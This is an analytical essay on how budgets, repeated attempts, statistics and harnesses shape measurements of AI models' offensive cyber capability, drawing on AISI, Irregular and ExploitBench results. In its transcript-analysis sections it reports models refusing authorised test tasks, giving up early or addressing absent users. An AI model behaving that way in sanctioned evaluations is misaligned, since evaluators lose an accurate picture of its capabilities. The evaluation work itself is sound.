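Individual attempts were cheap. At the 50-million-token limit, AISI's attempts cost around $10 on average, and the most expensive cost less than $60. Irregular's averages ranged from under $1 on easy tasks to $20 on medium and most hard ones, with a few approaching $100. Repetition raises the total, but at AISI's average, attempting 100 tasks five times each would cost only about $5,000 per model, a small expense for a test that may influence a release decision.

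AISI couldn't say how much of the improvement came from the models and how much from the scaffold, although comparing older and newer models in the same type of scaffold suggests that the model matters. There were enough attempts to show that success rises with budget, but too few to estimate the success rates precisely.

A limit of 50 million tokens soon stopped being generous. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that in December 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on AISI's hardest simulated network used 73.1 million tokens, took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Every completed run succeeded, so a 50-million-token limit would have made at least half of them fail.

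### Measuring success as a curve

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, June 2026) examined whether the same thing happens outside security. The AISI-led team tested three generations of models from Anthropic and three from OpenAI, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks in mathematics, software engineering, medicine and expert knowledge. Every model used the same simple ReAct loop, with compaction at 130,000 tokens and limits of 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt.

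Each model made ten attempts at every task. In five of them, the harness reported whether each submitted answer was right, and in the other five it only confirmed that it had received the answer. A model could submit up to 999 answers per attempt, but a second AI model ended the attempt if three answers in a row were essentially the same.

McFadyen and colleagues took their security results from earlier AISI data, not from this controlled experiment. The data covered 71 CTFs, with ten models and a 50-million-token limit, and The Last Ones, a simulated company network with 32 steps, with five models and a limit of up to 100 million tokens. The set-up was similar to the experiment's, but some of the models were different, and the models always received feedback from the harness on whether they had succeeded.

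To turn long attempts into a curve, let sᵢ be the final score of attempt i (1 for a success, 0 for a failure) and κᵢ the number of tokens used when the attempt first reached that score. The score of the attempt at a budget of t tokens is

Sᵢ(t) = sᵢ if κᵢ ≤ t, and 0 otherwise,

and the curve is the average over all N attempts:

S(t) = (1/N) × the sum of Sᵢ(t).

If one of three attempts succeeds after 2 million tokens, another after 30 million, and the last never does, the success rate is zero for budgets below 2 million tokens, one third from 2 million, and two thirds from 30 million. One set of long attempts therefore gives a score for every smaller budget. This assumes the model would have started the same way under a tighter limit, which is a reasonable assumption if it isn't told the limit.

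The curve cannot fall, because a right answer still counts even if the model later replaces it with a wrong one. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last answer in the attempts without feedback, scores dropped on most of the benchmarks.

They also needed a test for whether a curve was still rising when the budget ran out. They took the gain from the last doubling and converted it into percentage points per tenfold increase:

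g = (S(cap) − S(cap/2)) / log₁₀ 2.

Anything below 1 counted as weak growth. By this test, all ten models were still improving on the CTFs at 50 million tokens. But the test is very easy to pass, because two late successes in 355 attempts (71 tasks with five attempts each) are enough. The 8% of tasks that AISI's models solved only after 10 million tokens are better evidence that the late gains matter. On The Last Ones, three of the five models were still improving. The oldest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the newest, Claude Mythos Preview, had levelled off, probably because Sonnet 4.5 was stuck early in the attack and Mythos Preview had already completed most of it.

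The other five benchmarks varied widely. The table shows the average gain, in percentage points, from raising the usual budget to the one tested, from letting a model submit more than one answer, and from splitting the full budget into ten separate attempts. HealthBench's entry in the first gain column uses that benchmark's own point scale.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Tested budget (tokens) | Gain from larger budget | Gain from resubmitting | Gain from ten short attempts |
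|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 6.4 | 2.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 17.3 | 18.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 10.4 | 6.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 14.4 | 2.8 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 14.2 | 28.3 |

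HealthBench and SWE-Bench Pro both gained 0.3 points from larger token budgets. The HealthBench budget grew more than 600-fold, so extra tokens did very little under this set-up. The SWE-Bench Pro result is less informative because its budget was already generous and less than doubled. Also, when models were told whether their answers were right, only 0.3% of SWE-Bench Pro attempts ran out of tokens. The rest ended when the model gave a correct answer or the same wrong answer three times. The models may have run out of new answers to try, or the repetition rule may have stopped some attempts too soon.

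### Where newer models gain

A newer model can beat an older one by solving tasks the older one never solves, by solving the same tasks with fewer tokens, or by solving them more consistently. McFadyen and colleagues measured these separately as reach, efficiency and reliability. Reach is the share of tasks a model solves in at least two independent attempts, a rule meant to exclude lucky successes. For tasks within a model's reach, efficiency is the number of output tokens it needs for a solution, and reliability is the share of attempts that succeed.

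Reach improved with newer models on all six benchmarks in this analysis, which included the CTFs but not The Last Ones. Reliability improved on every benchmark except HealthBench, and efficiency improved on four. All three measures improved on the CTFs, where the gains in reach and reliability were largest on hard tasks. A newer model that solves harder tasks may look less efficient because its average includes them, so the researchers repeated the comparison using only tasks that every model could solve. They found much the same pattern.

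A small fixed budget hides these gains on hard tasks, so it can make progress look slower than it is. AISI's *More compute, more capability* measures this effect with the time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) at which a model has an 80% chance of success. One recent model's horizon on security tasks rose from about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens to about four hours with 50 million. Among leading models released over the previous year, the horizon grew about 60% faster when AISI used the larger budget. However, newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30% of tasks, depending on the task set.

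### Second chances and separate attempts

Letting models submit more than once raised scores on all five main benchmarks. Telling them whether their last answer was right helped further on Humanity's Last Exam, where repeated submissions added 25.2 points with feedback and 9.3 without. The extra benefit was smaller on SWE-Bench Pro (16.0 points with feedback and 12.7 without) and wasn't statistically significant on the other three. On TerminalBench, feedback mainly reduced the number of submissions models needed to get most of the gain, from 14 to 5.

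Real attackers may lack the feedback that AISI's models always had on the security tasks. An attacker can often see that an exploit has worked, and McFadyen and colleagues consider correctness feedback most realistic where something like running code can provide it. But nobody tells an attacker that a stolen file is the wrong one or that a password belongs to a decoy account. The curves for the security tasks may therefore be too high for attackers who would have to judge their own progress. The size of any overestimate can't be determined without a comparison run.

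Testers can also use a fixed token budget for one long attempt or several short ones. McFadyen and colleagues compared a single attempt with ten attempts that each had a tenth of the tokens, and counted a task as solved if any of the ten succeeded (a measure called pass@10). Ten short attempts did better on average on all five benchmarks. On HealthBench they overtook the single attempt at a total of only 23,000 tokens, but on FrontierMath, TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro, where each attempt involves a long series of steps, they did so only near the top of the budget range. Newer models gained less from splitting the budget, and three of them did worse on FrontierMath when it was split.

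McFadyen and colleagues didn't run this comparison on the security tasks, but splitting a token budget can leave each attempt too short to finish a long task. AISI estimates that The Last Ones would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model it tested finished with a budget under 30 million tokens. If a budget of 100 million tokens had been split into ten equal attempts, all ten would have failed.

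### When a bigger budget doesn't help

The international joint testing exercise gives the clearest evidence that raising token limits can add little. Seah and colleagues took finished attempts by the exercise's two models, with limits of 2.5 and 5 million tokens, and calculated how many would still have succeeded under smaller limits. One of the two, Model E, ran out of tokens in about 81% of its failed attempts on Cybench, but doubling the limit from 2.5 to 5 million tokens barely changed its success rate. For both models, the gains from additional tokens were already shrinking before 1 million.

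The transcripts suggest why. In 55.3% of Model E's attempts, an automatic check found the model repeating its reasoning almost word for word on consecutive steps, which used up its budget. Model F tended to give up instead and reached the limit in only 19% of its failed Cybench attempts. The exercise never went beyond 5 million tokens, so it can't rule out the kind of late success that AISI saw, but nothing in these transcripts makes one likely.

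ExploitGym reports a similar contrast between newer models. Under the two-hour limit, GPT-5.5 ran out of time on 36% of tasks and Mythos Preview on 24%. Wang and colleagues then gave Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 six hours per task. Opus 4.6 had about 15 successes within half an hour and almost none after that, while Mythos Preview kept adding successes well past two hours. Yet Opus 4.6 was one of the ten models still improving on AISI's CTFs at 50 million tokens. Whether more budget helps evidently depends on the tasks as well as the model, and most of ExploitGym was probably too hard for Opus 4.6 at any budget the testers would have paid for.

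The benefit of a larger budget also depends on the task. Kassianik and colleagues found that DeepSeek v4 Flash's success rate on Cybench rose from 76.1% at $0.80 per attempt to 86.4% at $2.10. On a defensive test, in which the model investigated past break-ins using security logs, doubling the cap from $2.10 to $4.20 raised its score only from 73.0% to 73.9%. AISI suspects that extra budget helps most where a model can check its own work, for instance by running code or trying out an exploit. If so, attack tasks are among those where a low cap most understates a model's capability.

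Seah and colleagues recommend plotting success against tokens for a comparable model before the main test and setting the token limit beyond the point where the curve flattens. This is sensible as long as the comparable model isn't older than the one being tested, because an older model's curve will often flatten sooner and the limit would then be too low.

### Extending the curve by calculation

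Since long attempts are expensive in bulk, it's tempting to run short ones and extend the line. Suppose a model solves 12% of tasks with 2 million tokens, 18% with 4 million and 24% with 8 million. Each doubling adds six points, so with t in millions of tokens,

S(t) = 12 + 6 × log₂(t/2).

At 64 million tokens, three doublings past the last measurement, the formula predicts 42%. It predicts 60% at 512 million.

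The formula can't be right everywhere, because it gives negative success rates below half a million tokens and, eventually, rates above 100%. Whether it holds as far as 64 million depends on why the line was straight in the first place. AISI's explanation is that tasks that take people longer also take models more tokens, so every increase in budget brings another slice of the task set within reach. Across 78 security tasks and 211 software tasks, the smallest number of tokens that any model needed rose with human working time, with an exponent of roughly 0.7 to 1.0. A task that takes a person ten times as long would then need about five to ten times as many tokens. (AISI's own rules of thumb, thousands of tokens for a one-minute task and millions for an hour-long one, imply a steeper rise, so neither is precise enough for setting a budget.)

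On this account, the slope depends partly on which tasks the testers happened to include. If the set in the example has no solvable tasks that need between 8 and 64 million tokens, the curve stays at 24% and the prediction is 18 points too high. If it has a cluster of long tasks that each need about 40 million, the curve may jump to 60%, and the prediction underestimates a serious capability. The model might also start looping as Model E did, or the scaffold's summaries might lose important details. The starting scores are also uncertain, because with 50 tasks and one attempt at each, a score of 24% has a standard error of six points, as much as the gain from a doubling.

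AISI is developing ways to forecast high-budget results from lower-budget attempts. Until such methods have a track record, an extrapolated score can help testers decide whether to do a longer run, but, unlike a measured score, it doesn't set a lower bound on the model's capability.

### Cost per success

A low success rate may not be reassuring if attempts are cheap. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* proposes reporting the expected cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. In one of Irregular's tests, a model exploited a misused encryption scheme in 1.7% of attempts. At $3.81 per attempt, that is about $224 per success, which many criminals could afford. In another test, the model had to move between machines and exploit a known flaw. It succeeded in 4.16% of attempts at $40.18 each, or $965 per success. Such estimates are rough when successes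 are rare. A rate of 4.16% could mean one success in 24 attempts, in which case one more success would have halved the cost per success.

The budget affects the result because failed attempts usually run until the limit, while successful ones stop early. Suppose testers make 100 attempts at a hard task, tokens cost $1 per million, and every failed attempt uses its full budget.

| Limit per attempt (tokens) | Successes in 100 attempts | Total cost | Cost per success |
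|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 1 | $200 | $200 |
| 5 million | 6 | $492 | $82 |
| 10 million | 20 | $934 | $47 |
| 20 million | 26 | $1,704 | $66 |
| 50 million | 30 | $3,864 | $129 |

With a limit of 2 million tokens per attempt, nearly every attempt ends before it can succeed. If the limit is 50 million, the 70 failed attempts account for $3,500 of the total cost. The cheapest limit is 10 million tokens, so an attacker who can retry as often as necessary should stop each attempt there.

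AISI and Irregular found this dip in their own data, and AISI suggests using it to choose a budget that captures as much capability as possible without overspending. The dip is a good guide to what an attack would cost, but a poor place to stop a test of the capability ceiling. In the example, stopping at 10 million tokens gives a success rate of 20%, while continuing raises it to 30%. The last four successes cost $540 each, but on another task the late successes might be the only ones, as on the 8% of AISI's tasks that needed more than 10 million tokens. Testers also have to pay for attempts that go past the dip to find it.

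Irregular limits the measure to certain attackers, mainly those with many possible targets and little to lose from a failed attempt. A state agency trying to enter one well-guarded system undetected cares more about succeeding within a few attempts than about saving a few hundred dollars. Prices also fall, so a cost in dollars needs a token count beside it to be useful a year later.

### What evaluators should disclose

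Published results often leave out the limits. McFadyen and colleagues reviewed 61 sources that report scores on their five main benchmarks, including research papers, developers' reports and leaderboards. Of these, 69% gave no token limit, 77% gave no time limit, and 93% gave no turn limit or cost limit. Almost half didn't specify how many answers a model could submit. Some of these tests may have had no such limit, but readers can't tell which.

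An evaluator should list every limit in force and say how many failed attempts each one ended. As Model E's record shows, these counts don't prove that the budget was too small, but if no attempt reached a limit, the budget didn't cause the failures. Readers also need to know whether token limits count text that the model re-reads and reasoning that it doesn't show, what the compaction settings were, how many submissions were allowed, and what feedback, if any, the model received.

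Testers should report the score as a curve across budgets, along with the number of tasks and attempts and whether the curve was still rising at the largest budget. Comparisons between old and new models should use the same range of budgets, because testing only at a small budget may hide most of the difference. For tasks that no attempt solved, Irregular asks testers to report how much they spent before stopping, including on tools and human help. A task still unsolved after $10,000 is much better evidence of a real limit than one they abandoned after $2.

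## Repeated attempts and what failures can prove

A model can fail a task nine times and solve it on the tenth attempt with the same harness. At each step, a language model gives every possible next token a probability, and the software that runs the model usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often it draws an unlikely one. Small differences build up over a long attempt. If the model opens a certain configuration file on turn 3 of one attempt but skips it in another, it has different information in each from then on. The target can also add randomness, for instance by storing a program's data at new memory addresses each time the program starts.

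Testers repeat tasks, which can show whether a model can ever solve a task and how often it does, but not always whether an attacker would know which attempt had worked. A model that succeeds twice in ten attempts solves the task about 20% of the time, but it may still be useless to an attacker who gets only one try or can't recognise a success.

### Estimating pass@k

The usual measure of repeated attempts is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. The standard estimator comes from Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, a study of OpenAI's early coding model Codex. If a tester makes n attempts at a task and c of them succeed, then

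pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain no success. With 2 successes in 10 attempts, pass@1 is 1 − 8/10, or 20%. For pass@5, there are 252 ways to pick five of the ten attempts, and 56 of them miss both successes, so the estimate is 1 − 56/252, or about 78%.

Putting the observed 20% into 1 − (1 − 0.2)⁵ gives 67%, but Chen and colleagues show that this method is biased. Its estimates are too low on average, because overestimating the success rate raises the result by less than an equal underestimate lowers it.

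The better formula is right on average, but a single estimate can still be far off. Two successes in ten attempts are compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a true success rate anywhere from 2.5% to 56%, so the true pass@5 could be anywhere from 12% to 98%. According to *Beyond Pass@k* (2026), the estimator requires independent attempts and an n that is reasonably large relative to k. When k equals n, the formula returns 100% if any attempt worked and 0% if none did. Chen and colleagues made 200 attempts per problem to estimate pass@k up to k = 100. Security testers can often make far fewer. Wei and colleagues note that OpenAI calculated pass@12 for its o3 and o4-mini models from 16 attempts.

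Wei and colleagues found that k, the number of attempts allowed per task, varied from 3 to 30 across published security tests. For a task that a model solves in 5% of attempts, pass@3 is 14% and pass@30 is 79%, so a pass@k score means little unless the reader knows k.

The best settings also depend on k. For one small model, Chen and colleagues got the highest pass@1 at a temperature of 0.2 and the highest pass@100 at 0.8, because varied attempts are more likely to include one that works. When Wei and colleagues trained a model on its own successful attempts, longer training raised pass@1 on the practice tasks but made the attempts more alike, which lowered pass@k at larger k. A harness tuned for single attempts may therefore understate what an attacker could achieve with a hundred.

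### Recognising the attempt that worked

A pass@k score depends on being able to tell which attempt worked. Chen and colleagues tested a version of Codex that solved 37.7% of a set of programming problems with one attempt each. With 100 attempts per problem and a set of tests to identify a correct program, it solved 77.5%. When the researchers instead picked the program from those 100 to which the model had given the highest average probability per token, it solved 44.5%.

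Wei and colleagues argue that attackers often have such a test, because a decrypted message is readable and a successful break-in gives access. But the target must also allow more than one try. An attacker can copy a program onto their own computer and attack it as many times as they like. If a login service locks the account after several wrong passwords, earlier attempts affect later ones, so Wei and colleagues set k to 1 for targets of this kind. The attacker can still practise on a replica first, so pass@1 after practice is the more relevant figure.

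Pass@k may underestimate a model's capability against targets that an attacker can reset. Wei and colleagues had a model rewrite its own task instructions after each failure, and it solved more InterCode CTF tasks than it did in the same number of attempts with unchanged instructions. The pass@k estimator doesn't apply to these attempts because each one depends on those before it.

### Best-of-n scoring

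Best-of-n scoring keeps the best result from n attempts. If attempts are graded pass or fail, the model passes if any attempt does. If attempts can earn partial credit, the tester has to choose between reporting the best single attempt and pooling everything that any attempt achieved.

For their main ExploitBench score, Lee and Brumley pool 16 capabilities across three runs. Suppose that in one run the model finds where a program keeps its data in memory but can't change it, and in another it can change memory but never finds the right address. The pooled score credits both capabilities, although an attack may need them together and neither run had both. The score therefore shows that the model can achieve each capability separately, but not that it can combine them.

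This problem doesn't affect ExploitBench's top capability level, running the attacker's own code, because a run has to complete the attack to be credited with it. Claude Mythos Preview reached that level on 18 of 41 flaws, with a median of two successful runs out of three on those 18. That median makes the model look more reliable than it is, since it leaves out the flaws on which all three runs failed. A model with a 10% chance of success per run on every flaw would average a 37% success rate on the flaws where at least one of three runs succeeded.

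Best-of-n scores are comparable only if every model gets the same number of runs. Lee and Brumley had five runs per flaw for Anthropic's models and three for the others, so they used only three of the five runs in the main comparison.

### What zero successes allow

Suppose every attempt fails. If the true success rate is p and the attempts are independent, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound:

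p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

When every attempt fails, the 95% upper bound on the model's true success rate is about 63% after 3 failures, 26% after 10 and 3% after 100. If the true rate were above the bound, a run of failures that long would happen less than 5% of the time. Three failures are therefore compatible with a model that succeeds in more than half of its attempts.

A model that fails 100 times in a row could still be a serious threat. A model with a 2% success rate has about an 87% chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts. At the 95% upper confidence bound on the success rate, that chance is 95% by construction. So a tester who has seen only failures in n attempts can't rule out a success rate at which an attacker with n attempts would very probably succeed.

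To show with 95% confidence that an attacker with 100 attempts has less than a 10% chance of success, a tester would need about 2,840 failures in a row, or about 28 for each attempt the attacker can make. In AISI's experiment with 50 million tokens per attempt, each attempt cost $10 on average. At that price, testing a single task would cost about $28,000. Evaluators will seldom be able to rule out rare successes on long tasks by repetition alone.

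The calculation depends on every attempt having the same success rate, on the attempts being independent, and on an oracle that recognises success. If testers add up ten failures on each of ten tasks, the 3% bound for 100 failures applies to the average success rate across those tasks. The rate on any one task could still be as high as 26%.

More importantly, the bound applies only to p(m, h, b, x), the success rate with one harness and one budget, not to the capability ceiling. If the isolated computer lacks a program that the task requires, a thousand failures show only that the model can't solve the task without that program, not whether it could solve the task with it.

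### Uncertainty across tasks and models

Evaluators usually want to measure performance on more than one task, but repeated attempts at the same tasks can make an overall score look more certain than it is. NIST's *New Report* (February 2026) distinguishes benchmark accuracy (performance on the tasks in the test) from generalized accuracy (performance on the wider population of similar tasks).

If a model attempts each of 40 tasks ten times, always solving 20 of them and never solving the rest, its score is 50%. Treating the 400 results as independent gives a standard error of 2.5 percentage points. This overstates the uncertainty about the model's performance on these 40 tasks, which is almost zero because every attempt at a given task had the same result. For similar tasks in general, 2.5 points is too low, since the tester has only 40 independent pieces of evidence and the standard error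 is about 8 points. Adding tasks would reduce that error, but more attempts at the same tasks would hardly change it.

AISI's method for such data is *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a set of hierarchical Bayesian models. The models are hierarchical because they group attempts by task, and tasks by subject or difficulty. They are Bayesian because they start from stated assumptions about plausible success rates and update them with the results. Each task's estimate also draws on results from related tasks, especially when the task has few attempts of its own.

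In a simplified version, task i has its own success rate θᵢ, and the number of successes cᵢ in nᵢ attempts follows

cᵢ ~ Binomial(nᵢ, θᵢ), with θᵢ ~ Beta(μφ, (1 − μ)φ).

Here μ is the average success rate for tasks of this kind, and φ controls how closely individual tasks' success rates cluster around it. If both were known, the estimate for a task would be (cᵢ + μφ) / (nᵢ + φ). With μ at 30% and φ at 1, a task with no successes has an estimated success rate of 7.5% after 3 attempts, 2.7% after 10 and 0.3% after 100. In practice, HiBayES estimates the equivalents of μ and φ from the data and reports a range of plausible values for each result.

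Luettgau and colleagues tried this on GAIA, a set of 165 tasks for general-purpose agents, with four AI models and ten attempts per task at each reasoning setting. Most tasks had a success rate of either 0 or 100%. A statistical model with a separate success rate for each task, like the formula above, fitted the results better than one without. If security tasks follow the same pattern, pass@10 may be only slightly higher than pass@1 on many of them, and testers would learn more from new tasks than from more attempts at the old ones.

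The ranges help when a safety decision depends on a threshold. Luettgau and colleagues give the example of a 25% limit, where scores of 24.9% and 25.1% would lead to opposite decisions despite being practically the same. A range shows whether the data can distinguish a model's score from the limit.

However, the estimate of 2.7% after ten failures is far below the 26% bound because it borrows information from the other tasks and assumes that this one resembles them. It is also a best guess, not an upper limit. Luettgau and colleagues treat two models as equivalent if one model's range lies inside the other's. With few attempts, a range can be wide enough to contain another simply for lack of data, so two models may be wrongly treated as equivalent. Statistical models also cannot correct for a harness that breaks in the same way every time.

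### Finding the cause in the transcripts

To find such faults, somebody has to read the transcripts or search them with software. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer et al., 2026) lists signs that help distinguish the causes of failure, and advises dealing with faults in the environment first because they can distort every other measurement. The table combines some of these signs with what a tester can learn from each kind of failure.

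| Cause of failure | Typical signs in the transcript | What the failure is evidence about |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | Tools work, but the model reasons wrongly or repeats a failed approach | The model's limits with this harness |
| Broken environment | Missing commands, denied permissions, timeouts, cut-off output | The harness |
| Refusal | The model declines outright or drifts to a different activity | Willingness under this prompt |
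| Early stopping | The model declares the task impossible or asks a user for help | Persistence under this prompt |
| Lack of budget | The model is still making progress when it reaches a limit | Performance up to that budget |

These causes can overlap, since a model that stops early may simply have run out of ideas.

Dubois and colleagues show the method on Cybench, where a model did unexpectedly badly in ten runs of the 40 tasks. They read some of the low-scoring transcripts and found that the agent had called certain steps too dangerous or had stopped halfway. A search for words such as "sorry" missed many cases because models refuse in different ways, so they had a second AI model sort whole transcripts into four groups, from earnest effort to persistent refusal. They recommend comparing such labels with human judgements, including on transcripts where the software found nothing, since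 checking only the positive results would not reveal missed cases.

Harness faults distort some measures more than others. If a fault randomly ruins one attempt in ten, a model that would otherwise always succeed still has a pass@5 of almost exactly 100%, but its chance of succeeding five times in a row falls to 59%. Kirgis and colleagues studied a test where agents handle airline customers' requests and found that faulty and ambiguous tasks had caused it to understate the leading agents' five-in-a-row success rate by nearly 50%.

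### AISI's case study

In October 2025, AISI analysed 6,390 transcripts of nine models attempting 71 private CTFs ten times each. Two unnamed developers had released the models between February 2024 and May 2025. All the models used a ReAct loop with a command line, Python, two tools for analysing compiled programs and a tool for submitting flags, with no limit on submissions. The newest model from each developer solved 55% of the tasks at least once, two to four times as many as the models from early 2024.

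An attempt ended only when the model submitted a correct flag, filled its context window or used 2.5 million tokens. Every failed attempt therefore ended at one of the two limits, whatever caused the failure. When a model stopped calling tools, the scaffold prompted it to continue, so even abandoned attempts kept using tokens. Counting the attempts that reached a limit would have made every failure look like the result of too small a budget.

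AISI first read a sample of failed attempts at ten tasks. It then compared the length and make-up of all the transcripts, and used keywords and another AI model to search some of them for particular statements. The worst problem was with a model labelled B4. About 30% of its transcripts were roughly 800 messages long, and 95% of B4's messages in those transcripts were refusals. B4 usually entered the refusals in the flag-submission tool, which it called 60,000 times in 710 attempts. Another model, B5, had a usage-policy warning in 31% of its transcripts.

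Three other models tended to give up gradually. They wrote long summaries, asked for help or said goodbye to a user who wasn't there. AISI also found that two reasoning models from one developer had hardly used their reasoning mode, although the testers had set it to "high". None of this was visible in the pass rates.

These findings limit what the failures can prove. If B4 failed a task ten times but refused in three of those attempts, only seven failures are evidence about its skill, and the upper bound rises from 26% to 35%. If it refused all ten times, the attempts give no upper bound.

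AISI didn't fix the problems and rerun the tasks, so it couldn't say how many more tasks the models would have solved, though it thought B4's pass rate might have been much higher. It also only spot-checked the AI model's labels. But searching 90 long transcripts for one type of statement cost only about £30.

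## Comparing general, specialised and vendor-built harnesses

AISI ran all nine models in that study through the same loop with the same tools. This makes scores easier to compare, since no model can score higher just because it had more turns or a better debugger. But the same harness doesn't suit every model equally well. In the international joint exercise, for example, one of two models sharing a scaffold often called tools that didn't exist, while the other rarely did. Adapting the harness to each model would bring scores closer to the models' capability ceilings, but differences in scores could then be due to the harnesses.

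With a common harness h₀, testers compare models m₁ and m₂ on a task by

p(m₁, h₀, b, x) − p(m₂, h₀, b, x).

Testers who care about ceilings want

C(m₁, x) − C(m₂, x),

where each model has its own best harness and budget. These differences can have opposite signs, so the model that wins under the common harness may have the lower ceiling.

The common harness is the right choice for testing whether a new model improves on the last one, because only the model changes. The tailored harness is needed when deciding whether to release a model, since attackers won't restrict themselves to a setup chosen for fairness. Tailored scores are comparable only if every model has had similar elicitation effort. If a team spends five weeks on one model and an afternoon on another, the difference in scores partly reflects the difference in effort.

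Vendor-built agents, such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, fall between general and specialised harnesses. Developers adapt these agents to their own models, though usually for programming, and anyone can install them. They are therefore a reasonable stand-in for the harness that an attacker with little skill in building one would use.

An evaluator can report two scores for each model: its score on a common harness and its best score on a harness tailored to it. The common-harness scores allow comparison between models, and the gap between a model's two scores is the minimum amount by which the common harness understates its ceiling.

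### Three harnesses, 41 flaws

Lee and Brumley compared harnesses in May 2026 on the 41 V8 browser-engine flaws in ExploitBench. They first ran nine models with a plain runner, which gave every model the same prompt and six tools and had no context management. They then repeated the test with a coached runner, which sent a message if the model went 50 turns without submitting anything, when it had used three quarters of its 300 turns, and whenever it stopped calling tools. For GPT-5.5 only, they also replaced the runner with Codex. They ran each combination of model, flaw and harness three times, for a total of 2,337 runs.

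The table counts the flaws on which a model reached each stage in at least one of three runs. V8 has a sandbox, a walled-off region of memory meant to contain the damage from a flaw. The middle stage is gaining some control over memory inside the sandbox, and the last stage is running the attacker's code.

| Model and harness | Triggered the flaw | Some control inside the sandbox | Ran own code | Mean cost per run |
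|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, plain | 37 | 35 | 18 | $204 |
| Mythos Preview, coached | 38 | 37 | 16 | $299 |
| GPT-5.5, plain | 27 | 13 | 0 | $51 |
| GPT-5.5, coached | 32 | 22 | 0 | $67 |
| GPT-5.5, Codex | 31 | 20 | 1 | $10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, plain | 23 | 16 | 0 | $28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, coached | 11 | 8 | 0 | $20 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, plain | 24 | 12 | 0 | $30 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, coached | 27 | 12 | 0 | $46 |

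At the middle stage, Gemini 3.1 Pro did better than GPT-5.5 with the plain runner (16 flaws to 13) but much worse with coaching (8 to 22). Each comparison ran both models in the same harness, so using a common harness doesn't guarantee that the ranking would hold in a different one.

The coached Gemini runs had about three times as many API failures (errors in the interface through which the runner calls the model), which ended attempts early. The number of flaws on which Gemini managed to run the patched code fell from 40 to 29, although even the weakest models in the test managed this on 40 or 41. Gemini almost certainly hadn't lost the ability to read a patch, so connection faults probably caused at least part of its drop, and the results don't show that it can't use advice.

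GPT-5.5's gain is also hard to interpret. A capability counts only once the model submits a program that demonstrates it, and one of the coaching messages asks the model to submit whatever it has. GPT-5.5 may therefore have already done the work for some of the nine extra flaws but not submitted it. This doesn't affect an estimate of the model's upper limit, because the model could do the work either way, but it makes it harder to tell whether coaching improves the model's reasoning.

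Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had not released to the public, fell from 18 successes with the plain harness to 16 with the coached one, but the drop may be due to chance. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's own account of the results, counts 21 flaws on which the model ran its own code with at least one of the two harnesses. If that count comes from the same runs as the separate totals, the model succeeded with both harnesses on 13 flaws, with only the plain one on five and with only the coached one on three. A split of five to three is weak evidence that coaching hurts. The pooled figure shows that three runs with one harness missed some of what the model could do.

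With Codex, GPT-5.5 reached full code execution on one flaw, at turn 165 and a cost of $17.80. With the plain runner, it had already reached the last step before that on the same flaw. Codex also cost about a fifth as much per run, because it manages the context and lets the model stop early. The Codex runs got further than the plain ones at most stages, although stopping early would normally be a concern when measuring a model's upper limit.

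### How much of the score belongs to the model

Lee and Brumley conclude that the model matters far more than the harness. Codex added full code execution on one flaw, while replacing GPT-5.5 with Mythos Preview added it on 18, without a special scaffold. Their conclusion is convincing at the top of the scale, because no harness they tried brought a publicly available model anywhere near Mythos Preview.

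At the middle stage, by contrast, the choice of harness changed the result more than the choice of model did among models of roughly similar strength. The plain-runner scores of Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5, Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranged from 10 to 16 flaws, a spread of six. Coaching changed GPT-5.5's score by nine and Gemini's by eight.

The experiment also tested only three harnesses, all of them general-purpose and none with tools written specially for attacking browsers. The gap of one flaw between the plain runner and Codex is therefore only a lower bound on what a better harness could add.

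ExploitGym ran each model in the agent its developer recommends, which was Claude Code for both Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6. With the two-hour limit and some security defences switched off, Mythos Preview exploited the intended flaw on 157 of the 898 tasks and Opus 4.6 on 15, according to Cheng and colleagues. So a tenfold gap between the models remained when each had its vendor's harness, although the time limit and the agent may still have suited one of them better.

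The consulting firm Booz Allen, by contrast, concludes in *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) that a harness can matter as much as the model or more. The report introduced the Cyber Weapon Index, which ranked 18 models by averaging their scores for finding flaws in compiled programs and for getting through the stages of an attack on a defended company network. Each model had an attacker's computer and issued commands one at a time, with no list of tools or other scaffolding. Claude Mythos came first with 80, and Claude Sonnet 5 came 15th with 13. But the firm says that Claude Sonnet "rivaled" Mythos when it had an attack harness.

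The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* describes this as a gap of 67 points closed by plumbing. The published numbers don't support that. Booz Allen gives no score for the run with the harness, no number of attempts and no description of what the harness did. Sonnet 5 scored 0 for finding flaws and 27 for the network attack. If the harness raised only the attack score, to Mythos's 86, the index would come to

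(0 + 86) / 2 = 43,

which is well short of 80. "Rivaled" most likely refers to the network attack alone. The comparison also sets Sonnet with a harness against Mythos without one, so it can't show what the harness would have added to Mythos. And The Next Web points out that Booz Allen launched a product for disrupting autonomous attacks alongside the index, which gives it an interest in alarming results.

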